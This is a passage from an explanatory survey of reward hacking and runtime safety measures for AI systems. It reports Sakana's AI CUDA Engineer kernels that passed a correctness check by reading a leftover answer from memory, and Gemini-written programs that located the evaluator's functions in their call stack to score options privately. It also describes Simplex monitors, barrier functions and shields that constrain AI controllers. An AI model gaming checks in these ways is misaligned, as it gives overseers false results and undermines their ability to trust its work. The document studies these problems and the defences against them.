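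AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that examines an experiment before it starts. The AlphaEvolve team listed the reward hacks they had already seen in its prompt. Users can also run a small test first and inspect the results. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was effective at finding common reward hacks in advance, but that new ones still commonly emerged during runs, as one would expect with a reviewer working from a list of past hacks. The evidence for the agent is also thin, as Bäuerle and colleagues concede in calling such tools simple first attempts.

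### Proofs checked in Lean

The 2023 FunSearch paper placed theorem proving outside the method's scope because FunSearch needed a score that improved gradually, and a proof is either valid or invalid. Language models have since become good enough to write whole proofs, and a user then needs only a pass-or-fail check.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. An author states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A proof that passes is correct, no matter how strange the argument is or whether a human or an AI wrote it.

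Many of the first AI proofs of 2026 answered questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left behind more than a thousand problems. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean. One proof settled Erdős problem 728, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as an open but minor problem that known methods were enough to solve. Later in the year, a system called LeanMarathon wrote complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two papers, covering four Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the proofs contain no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved.

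Requiring Lean excludes some good work. Only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so an AI that has to prove everything there has fewer earlier results to build on. It may have to prove a theorem that a human would just cite. An AI that writes in ordinary language can use the whole literature, but then somebody has to read the proof to check it.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

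Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended question. Suppose a mathematician asks whether every whole number has some property, meaning only the positive ones. If the formal version includes zero and zero lacks the property, Lean will accept a one-line disproof that leaves the mathematician's question unanswered.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems marked "Open" in an online database of Erdős problems. Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language rather than Lean, and it returned 212 that it rated as possibly correct. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows:

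| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not in the intended sense | 50 | 25% |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers. But if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, it would have passed all 63 technically correct answers, including the nearly four in five that did not solve the intended problem. The share of useful answers would then have risen from 6.5 percent to about 21 percent.

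Many of the misreadings occurred because Aletheia's instructions didn't explain the database's conventions, so it often used the wrong one of two legitimate meanings of a technical term. Better instructions should prevent many of these errors. In other cases the problem was faulty because someone had left out a condition or copied it wrongly.

Erdős problem 75 shows how hard such a fault can be to find. The problem is whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists, and Aletheia correctly showed that one does, using a published theorem. The solution wasn't trivial, and the database had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it properly in two others. Checking the proof against the question, or the question against its cited source,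 would not have revealed the error.

Only five of the 13 good answers appeared to be new, and three of those solved only part of a problem. In five other cases, Aletheia had located a published solution. In the remaining three, it found a solution by itself, as far as the team could tell, but people later discovered an earlier one. The team had counted nine new results before a final search of the literature. Its experts thought that none of the five new results would justify a research paper alone, though one led to a more general result that did.

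Something similar happened with Erdős problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a correct solution, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues found searching for such precedents harder than checking the proofs. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces an argument from its training data without credit, and Lean can't detect that either.

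A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it captures the right problem. That is usually much less work than reading the proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof many pages. It is also easier for a famous problem, whose wording generations of mathematicians have examined, than for an obscure one in a long list. AI has since settled some famous problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of much harder Erdős problems, cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. It also cites the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. That counterexample became public in a very short social media post. Where a new idea has no checker, experts have to judge the idea itself, as a later section describes.

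### The AI CUDA Engineer

People often care about a program's speed, which a checker has to measure rather than prove. On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for speeding up CUDA kernels. These are small programs, written with Nvidia's CUDA platform, that run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a popular AI software library, into CUDA kernels. The system ran both versions of an operation and counted the kernel as correct if their outputs agreed within a small tolerance. An evolutionary search similar to FunSearch's then looked for faster versions. The team tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks from Stanford.

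In the reported results, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few kernels ran at least 50 times as fast. Sakana advertised gains of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

Users of the social network X tested the published kernels, and one found that the system made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. Beyer also said that Sakana's team should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

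Sakana published a correction on February 22, in a post copied on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, and thanked outside testers, naming the X user @main_horse. The system had found what Sakana called a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana apologized, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper.

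Sakana didn't explain the exploit in detail in that statement, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated version of the benchmark, describes a common trick. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. It then runs a kernel that does nothing. If the system assigns the same memory to the kernel's output, the evaluator reads the old answer and marks the kernel correct. The kernel gets an excellent score because it finishes very quickly.

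Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, mentions that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing the output of a PyTorch run. The company therefore had some warning, but fixing that loophole evidently left others open.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that preliminary results put the real improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarized a Nikkei Asia article. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast. The original median of 1.52 falls in that range, perhaps because a few absurd values hardly move a median. The cheating mainly distorted the headline figures, which came from the extreme results, where cheating is most likely to appear.

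### Stricter benchmarks

Seven months later, a Sakana team published a tougher benchmark called robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed the original KernelBench checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The new benchmark tests kernels under more varied conditions and covers the calculations for training a neural network as well as running one. Language models first screen out kernels that look incorrect, so fewer need testing on hardware.

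The Stanford lab revised KernelBench too. Many of its original tasks took only microseconds, so the fixed delay in starting a kernel could hide real differences in speed. The lab enlarged those tasks until each took 1 to 15 milliseconds. It also let users test kernels on more varied random inputs, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by handling only typical values.

A program could solve some tasks without doing the intended computation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark for this and similar reasons. One such task is to apply a function called softmax to a list of n numbers and average the results. Softmax turns the numbers into fractions that add up to 1, so the average is always 1/n, and a program can return it without reading the numbers.

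Such a program isn't obviously cheating, since its output is always right and a good engineer who noticed the shortcut would use it. The only problem is that the shortcut doesn't show that an AI can write fast kernels. By contrast, a kernel that reads a leftover answer from memory would fail outside the test, where there would be no answer to read.

People can separate such cases by reading the code, but this takes time. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 tasks, a review process went through the Sakana kernels that had passed as correct, starting with the fastest. It rejected any that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and stopped when it accepted one or ran out. The Stanford lab also recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring kernel, because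 models keep finding new exploits after people fix the known ones. Language-model agents also cheat on other kinds of tasks, and a later section gives the rates.

### What the hardware allows

A simple calculation can expose some false speed claims without anyone reading the code. Dividing the number of operations a task requires by the chip's peak operations per second gives a minimum time, and any kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the work. The same reasoning applies to moving data in and out of memory.

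Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Each of the 4,096² entries in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096³ operations. The chip also has to read the two matrices and write the answer, at two bytes per number.

| Requirement | Amount | H100's peak rate | Minimum time |
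|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 137 billion operations | 990 trillion per second | 0.138 ms |
| Moving data | about 100 million bytes | 3.35 trillion per second | 0.03 ms |

The chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, is the shortest possible running time. Suppose PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds and somebody claims a kernel that is 50 times as fast. That kernel would have to finish in 0.004 milliseconds, about 34 times faster than the chip can do the arithmetic. No kernel could be more than 1.45 times as fast as PyTorch here (0.2/0.138). Real kernels never use the chip perfectly, so the lab advises a closer look even at one that reaches the limit.

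The figure of 137 billion operations assumes the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, but some methods need fewer multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, discovered in 1969, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, which would lower the arithmetic limit by up to an eighth each time a program applies it. A time slightly under 0.138 milliseconds could therefore be a real discovery, but 0.004 milliseconds is impossible because moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds with any method.

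Sakana's results included a speed-up of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. This could well be real, although it sounds as suspicious as the other large claims. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a program that skips the zeros needs only 4,096² multiplications, 4,096 times fewer than one that treats them like any other numbers. If PyTorch's version does the unnecessary multiplications, an enormous speed-up is possible. A rule that rejected every speed-up above, say, ten times would have discarded this result along with the fake ones.

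The hardware limit rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses every cheat that claims only a modest speed-up. A kernel that secretly calls a fast library function and reports a speed-up of 1.3 times would pass, because that speed-up is physically possible. The limit is therefore useful for removing impossible results with little effort, before people or other tests examine the plausible ones.

For tasks with no known physical limit, researchers sometimes set a score cutoff based on experience. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a program search on a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. Some programs, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the chain of functions that had called them for names such as "eval" and "sim". They then used those functions to score many options privately and submitted the best. The best legitimate programs scored about 0.01, and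 those that cheated this way typically scored more than 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

Unlike the hardware limit, that cap depends on the best legitimate result so far, so it would also discard a legitimate program that beat the record by more than half, which is the kind of result such a search is meant to find. The researchers had discovered the cheating by reading the programs. If they also read the programs above the cap before discarding them, they could keep any that were legitimate.

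## A fusion controller that worked by straining the machine

Like a program search, a fusion controller can run many trials on a computer, but eventually someone has to connect it to the real machine, where a bad action can break something.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Researchers hope nuclear fusion in such plasmas will one day generate electricity. In a post quoted in Freethink's *First AI controls plasma inside fusion reactor*, DeepMind and its partners explained that the plasma must never touch the vessel's walls, because contact would cool it and could cause damage.

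Magnetic coils around the vessel shape the plasma and hold it in place. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable because any drift up or down keeps growing. In the tallest plasma DeepMind tried, an uncorrected drift would multiply by about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds (a growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz). A drift of a hundredth of a millimeter would reach a centimeter in about five milliseconds. The controller therefore adjusts the coils 10,000 times a second.

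Engineers usually handle this with several controllers. They calculate coil currents in advance, choose which coils will control which quantity, and design a separate feedback loop for each quantity. Other software estimates the plasma's shape during the experiment. This works well, but every new shape takes a lot of expert design work.

### Training in a simulator

Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced all of this with one neural network in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). DeepMind developed the network with the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs a research tokamak called TCV at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The network receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits. Two "ohmic" circuits drive the current through the plasma. Sixteen circuits shape the plasma, eight on the inner side of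 the ring and eight on the outer side, and the last is a fast-acting circuit inside the vessel.

The team trained the network in a simulator called FGE, which calculates how the coils and the plasma affect each other. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The team randomly varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments, so that the network would work even when their exact values were unknown. The team then ran the network on TCV without adjusting it further. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after about 0.09 seconds.

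*Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists 18 possible reward terms. Fifteen describe the plasma, including its current, position, height-to-width ratio, and distance from the target outline. The other three concern the machine: the currents in the shaping coils, the difference between the two ohmic currents, and any voltage request outside the permitted range.

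The training software converts each term to a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores so that the worst counts most. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted average as the reward, giving a score x a weight proportional to e^(αx), with α negative. If three equally important terms score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their ordinary average is 0.67, but with α at −5 the reward is only 0.24. Improving the worst term therefore raises the reward far more than perfecting the others.

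The team also wrote limits into the simulator. A run ended early, with a large penalty, if a coil current went too high or the plasma strayed too far from its target. It also ended if the edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field twists at the plasma's edge, left its permitted range. Other limits kept the network away from conditions that FGE was known to simulate poorly. Apart from these limits, Degrave and colleagues wanted the reward to be "minimally specified", to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible.

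The results on TCV were good. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 2 centimeters in the outline a reasonable aim, and the network did better in every case they measured:

| Plasma | Typical error in current | Typical error in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sequence of changes in current, height and position | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as it is wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
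| Shape proposed for ITER, a much larger reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The network also held two separate plasma "droplets" in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which nobody had done on TCV before, according to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*.

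### Two accounts of the coils

Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 podcast interview with Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project. He said the EPFL physicists, who had spent years refining their controllers, were amazed when a neural network kept a plasma stable. But it had used "coils that were not meant to keep the plasma stable", which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller said that a human engineer would have known better. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked DeepMind not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break something. Dharna and colleagues add that the team retrained the network without those coils, and that the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

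The 2022 paper doesn't include this story, but a note to one of its figures describes something similar. When the reward had no term for keeping the currents in the two ohmic coils close together, the network tended to use the E coils, the shaping coils on the inner side, in place of one of the ohmic coils. This caused electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Degrave and colleagues added such a term in later experiments.

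These are probably two accounts of the same episode, but they differ on what the coils were doing and how the team fixed the problem. Riedmiller spoke of stabilizing the plasma, while the note concerns the coils that drive its current. Dharna and colleagues report that the team removed coils, but the paper describes a new reward term and doesn't mention the physicists' request or any fear that something would break. Degrave and colleagues report disabling only one coil, the fast one inside the vessel, which they turned off for the droplets because they thought its field was unnecessary.

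The published evidence favors the reward term. It appears in Felici's list, and the network that Tracey and colleagues trained a year later still controlled all 19 circuits. The team may have removed some coils for a while during early experiments, or Riedmiller may have meant a different incident. Riedmiller is quoted on the strain and the request, but not on the removal or the retraining.

### Why nobody had written the limit down

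Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the network achieved its designers' goal, a stable plasma. The strategy was new and effective, but it had a harmful side effect that the reward didn't measure. The physicists rejected it once they understood its effects, so it wasn't beneficial novelty.

Conventional controllers usually keep the ohmic coils and the shaping coils strictly separate. A controller built that way can't use the E coils as a substitute for an ohmic coil, so it avoids this kind of strain without an explicit rule. When DeepMind replaced the separate controllers with one network, it also removed that protection, probably without anyone realizing it was there.

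The written limits on coil current were not enough, because the force on a coil depends on its own current multiplied by the surrounding magnetic field, which comes partly from neighboring coils. Suppose two neighboring coils each have a current limit of 1, the force between them is the product of their currents, and the structure can bear a force of 0.5. Running both coils at full current stays within both limits but produces a force of 1, twice what the structure can bear.

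The same freedom also produced a beneficial solution that nobody had specified. When Degrave and colleagues asked the network only for a certain position and current, it made the plasma round, which removed the vertical instability. The reward did not separate this solution from the one that strained the machine, but people who knew how TCV was built could tell them apart.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the most critical safety failures often come from assumptions experts forget to state, rather than from rules they get wrong. One incident can't show how often that happens, but this one fits the argument. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have a physicist look through the simulated runs before the network controls TCV. FGE calculates the current in every coil, so the physicist might have noticed the odd use of the E coils, but only if somebody had thought to look at the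 coils as well as the plasma.

### What each repair would still allow

Removing the coils from the network's control is the most reliable repair, because the network then can't misuse them, however badly the training went. But this also prevents every harmless use, including small, brief corrections. Losing the E coils would be especially limiting, because they make up half of the coils that shape the plasma. Removal makes more sense for a coil that a task doesn't need, such as the fast coil in the droplet experiment. Even then, the network might learn to combine its remaining coils in a harmful way.

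A penalty in the reward leaves every coil available, so the network can still find unusual uses for them. Since the worst score counts most, the network can't easily make up for a heavy penalty with a slightly more accurate outline. But the term that Degrave and colleagues added uses the difference between two currents as a stand-in for strain, so it discourages harmless differences and misses any strain that occurs while the currents are equal. Nothing calculates the reward once the network is running on the tokamak, as Tracey and colleagues point out, so a penalty can make a harmful strategy less likely but can't stop one.

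The third repair is to have the simulator calculate the forces and end any run in which they exceed what the structure can bear. This would allow the most novelty. The network could even use the E coils in place of an ohmic coil if it kept the forces low enough. In the example of the two coils, limiting each current separately would mean capping both at about 0.7 to guarantee safety. That would forbid running one at 1 and the other at 0.3, which a limit on the force itself would allow because the force is only 0.3.

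This repair may not have needed much new software. Felici lists monitoring "coil current and force limits" among FGE's functions, although the slides' example reasons for ending a training run include current limits but not force limits. The main risk is that the force model could be wrong. If the best strategies use a lot of force, training will push the network up to the limit, where even a small error could matter. Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warned against treating simulation results as truth. A sensible team would therefore set the simulated limit well below the real one.

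A team could also use these repairs in turn. It could take the coils away from the controller as soon as the physicists object, measure or calculate how much strain the structure can withstand, and then give the coils back with a limit on force. The ban would then last only until the team knew how much strain was safe.

None of these repairs would help with a limit nobody has thought of. In Outgrow's *Marketer of the Month Podcast with Martin Riedmiller*, Riedmiller said that reinforcement learning should usually stay "within a safety envelope", so that the system remains safe whatever the agent tries. But on TCV, an envelope containing only the limits already written down would not have ruled out the new strategy. The team learned about the missing limit from an experiment that the machine survived. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions,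 in which the controller loses control of the plasma. For tokamaks that can't tolerate some kinds of disruption, they recommend separate protection, such as an automatic cutoff or a simpler backup controller like those described in the next section.

### Learned control in 2025

Researchers have since used learned controllers on other tokamaks, including DIII-D in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes controllers that performed well when the heating power went outside the range used in training. That is evidence for a wider envelope than the training alone would justify, but only for changes in heating power. NEI Magazine reports nine successful experiments on DIII-D with a learned controller, too few to reveal rare failures.

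*Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* describes a controller that can manage an entire experiment without a preprogrammed schedule of control settings. According to the paper, a carefully designed reward helped make up for differences between the simulator and the real machine. So people still control much of what the network does by choosing its reward, as they did on TCV in 2022.

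*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) sets limits in a different way. It deals with shutting a plasma down, when operators try to lower its current and energy before it ends. The researchers trained a model on 311 past experiments, only five of which came from the high-performance conditions that matter most for a future reactor. They then used reinforcement learning to search for ways to shut down that would, given the model's uncertainty, have a high probability of avoiding several known instabilities. Tests on TCV showed statistically significant improvements in the current and energy left at the end.

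When the limit is a probability, the plan has to stay well away from an instability where the model is uncertain, and it can move closer as new data reduce the uncertainty. The researchers retrained the model as results came in, and in one experiment they made their predictions before raising the plasma current 20 percent above its usual level. But the calculation covers only the instabilities they included, so a mechanical limit like the one in the earlier TCV experiments would affect the plan only if somebody added it.

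## AI pilots with a safety monitor and a backup controller

A strategy that works well in simulation can wreck a real fighter aircraft or tokamak. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s in close combat. A program called Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat the programs of seven other teams. It then won all five rounds against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger".

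According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco usually turned toward its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), the organizers' account, DeMay, White and colleagues call these accurate forward gun attacks a key to Heron's success.

Training rules forbid pilots from practicing this attack. Aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, and gunshot angles are limited to 135 degrees, which excludes nearly head-on shots. The simulation included neither rule, and both aircraft routinely broke them, program manager Daniel Javorsek said in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Falco therefore broke none of the rules it had been given. Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, thought that the training rules build habits in human pilots that the program could exploit.

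The attack could count as beneficial novelty in combat, but not in training, where it would risk two lives for practice. Banger said of combat against a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". An aircraft that destroys another at close range may still fly into the debris, which is another reason for the 500-foot rule.

The simulation also made attacking easier than it would be in the air. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, and it did damage by holding its opponent inside a narrow cone instead of aiming and firing a gun. The Next Web reported that Javorsek wondered whether the AI was "latching onto some weird digital artifact". When defending, Heron's earlier versions flew below the minimum permitted altitude almost half the time, which would have been fatal in a real aircraft. Heron corrected this through training before the final, where Banger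 took the last fight down to that altitude and Falco stayed above it.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The agents flew it 12 times in December 2022, at first against simulated opponents. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, the last of which included the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft practiced defensive maneuvers before moving on to nose-to-nose engagements, and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a closing speed that covers that distance in just over a second.

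Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The AI followed all the training rules, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Its closest approach was four times the training minimum and 20 times Falco's closest pass. When asked who had won, the new program manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely (Defense One, 2024). The flights are therefore good evidence that an AI pilot can follow the rules, but they don't measure how much fighting ability it loses by doing so.

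The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the aircraft overnight and flew it the next morning. Normally, a change to flight-critical software requires new checks, because the old evidence no longer applies. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credited the X-62A's "safety trip system", which let the team fly a changed agent within hours without raising airworthiness or safety issues. Most of the safety evidence concerned the trip system and the pilots, which stayed in place each time the AI changed.

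The AI in the 2023 dogfights didn't have to find its opponent. Hefron explained in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* that the plan was for a data link to pass information between the two aircraft. In April 2026 an agent in the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor instead, and made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests of improved safety rules for keeping an AI within limits set by its operators. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, one of a group the Air Force is adapting for such tests.

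### The Simplex design

Engineers call the general form of this arrangement a Simplex architecture. It has an unverified controller, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, along with the runtime monitor and backup controller introduced earlier. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor estimates the aircraft's present state and predicts where the action would take it.
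3. A switching rule decides whether that predicted state is acceptable.
4. If it is, the aircraft carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over until the rule allows the unverified controller to resume.

The backup controller might only level the wings and climb. The unverified controller can try anything, including tactics that no pilot has thought of, as long as the switching rule transfers control to the backup in time.

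The safety monitor must hand over while the backup controller can still keep the aircraft within its limits. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why it can be too late to hand over when the next action would break a limit, such as a minimum altitude. A diving aircraft may still be above the minimum altitude but have no room left to pull out, so the backup controller can't prevent a crash. Looking several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the last chance to recover may come even earlier.

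The rule has to use a *recoverable set* instead. This is a set of safe states that the aircraft never leaves if the backup controller takes over in one of them. If every permitted action ends in the recoverable set, the backup controller can always take over and keep the aircraft safe. Miller and colleagues prove this by induction. The aircraft starts in the set, and neither a permitted action nor the backup controller can take it out.

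### Three hundred meters, or 450

Engineers often describe a safe set with a function h(x), where x is the state of the system. States in which h(x) is zero or more are safe, and the rest are not. For an aircraft descending toward a minimum altitude, or floor, the state could be its height above the floor, z, and its rate of descent, v. If the backup controller takes t seconds to react and then slows the descent at a rate a, a suitable function is

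h = z − vt − v²/(2a).

The last two terms are the height lost while the backup controller reacts and while it brakes. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, the reaction takes 1 second and the braking is 25 m/s². The aircraft loses 100 m during the reaction and 200 m during the braking (100²/50), so it needs to be 300 m above the floor. At 250 m, h is −50. The aircraft is still above the floor, but the backup controller can no longer prevent it from going below.

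Engineers rarely know such numbers exactly, so they add a margin. A 50 percent margin raises the requirement from 300 m to 450 m. An AI pilot at 400 m could then no longer descend at 100 m/s, although this would be safe if the original numbers were right. At 300 m, the fastest permitted descent would fall from 100 m/s to about 78 m/s. The margin would rule out a tactic that depended on a steep dive close to the floor, and the AI might never discover it.

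The margin may still be worth having, because small errors in the numbers add up quickly:

| Reaction time | Braking | Height needed at 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 m/s² | 300 m |
| 1 second | 20 m/s² | 350 m |
| 2 seconds | 25 m/s² | 400 m |
| 2 seconds | 20 m/s² | 450 m |

If the backup controller might be twice as slow as expected and its braking a fifth weaker, 450 m is exactly right. The margin blocks maneuvers needlessly only if engineers can rule out that combination. They can do so by measuring, which is how the quadrotor in the next section widens its safe range.

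### Barrier functions and shields

A switching rule leaves the unverified controller in full control until the last moment, then removes all of its control. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler method. It is a function like h with a limit on how fast h may fall, typically a fixed multiple of h. The aircraft can approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and can't cross. A filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break the limit with the closest action that satisfies it.

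To act this gently, the filter has to intervene earlier. Suppose it lets h fall by at most half its current value each second. In a steady descent at 100 m/s, h falls by 100 m every second, so the filter intervenes once h drops below 200 m. The aircraft is then 500 m above the floor, 200 m higher than where the backup controller would have to take over. Letting h fall faster would delay the filter, but would also require sharper braking near the boundary.

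The shape of the barrier function can also waste space. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires barrier functions to be affine, so their boundaries are straight lines or flat surfaces. These are easy to compute but overly conservative. In the example, the height the aircraft needs rises along a curve, from 100 m at 50 m/s to 300 m at 100 m/s. Any straight line that stays on or above this curve from 0 to 100 m/s puts the minimum height at 50 m/s at 150 m or more, at least 50% higher than necessary.

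When a system chooses from a list of separate actions, engineers can use a *shield*. One kind removes unsafe actions before the AI chooses, and another replaces an unsafe choice after the AI makes it. To build a shield, a computer models the situation as a game against the environment and finds the actions after which the AI can still stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The best shields are "maximally permissive", meaning they remove only the actions that fail this test.

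A shield can be less strict than the Simplex rule based on a recoverable set. For example, an aircraft might be able to fly under a bridge and out the other side, but have a backup controller that can only climb. Climbing while under the bridge would cause a crash, so that position is outside the recoverable set and the Simplex rule forbids the maneuver. A shield permits it because a safe way out exists, even though the backup controller can't fly it. With Simplex, the AI's freedom depends partly on what its backup controller can do, so engineers can widen the envelope by verifying a better one.

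The calculation has to cover every state the system can reach, which takes too long for large problems. For systems that move continuously, no general method can find a maximally permissive shield. When outcomes are uncertain, a *probabilistic shield* blocks any action whose chance of keeping the system safe is below a threshold. Designers can lower the threshold to let the AI take more risks. Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers used this method to enforce 43 safety properties in 31 Atari video games, and that it produced the safest agents then available for those games.

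None of these methods can determine whether a limit is appropriate for the situation. A perfect shield built from the training rules would have blocked Falco's head-on attack whether in the simulator, over a training range or in a war, including the shot that Banger wanted Falco to take. Operators would have to give the shield different limits for combat.

### Measuring the cost of caution

Miller and colleagues measured how much more of the time a better switching rule can leave the unverified controller in charge. They simulated vehicles that followed a leader without hitting it or any obstacles. The conventional rule computed all the states the vehicle might reach and switched to the backup controller if any was unsafe. The new rule was a small neural network that learned by trial and error when to switch.

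The network earned one point for each time step in which it used the unverified controller and received a large penalty for a collision. With the settings Miller and colleagues used, a run could earn at most 200 points, because later points counted for less. The penalty for the longer runs was about 1,485 points, large enough that even a collision at the end would cancel the most the network could earn. Miller and colleagues prove that, with a penalty this large, the best switching rule is also safe, provided that a safe one exists.

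They then tested both rules on 100 randomized runs of each scenario:

| Scenario | Conventional rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another on a straight road | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a leader around curves | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft avoiding the ground and buildings | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following one leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

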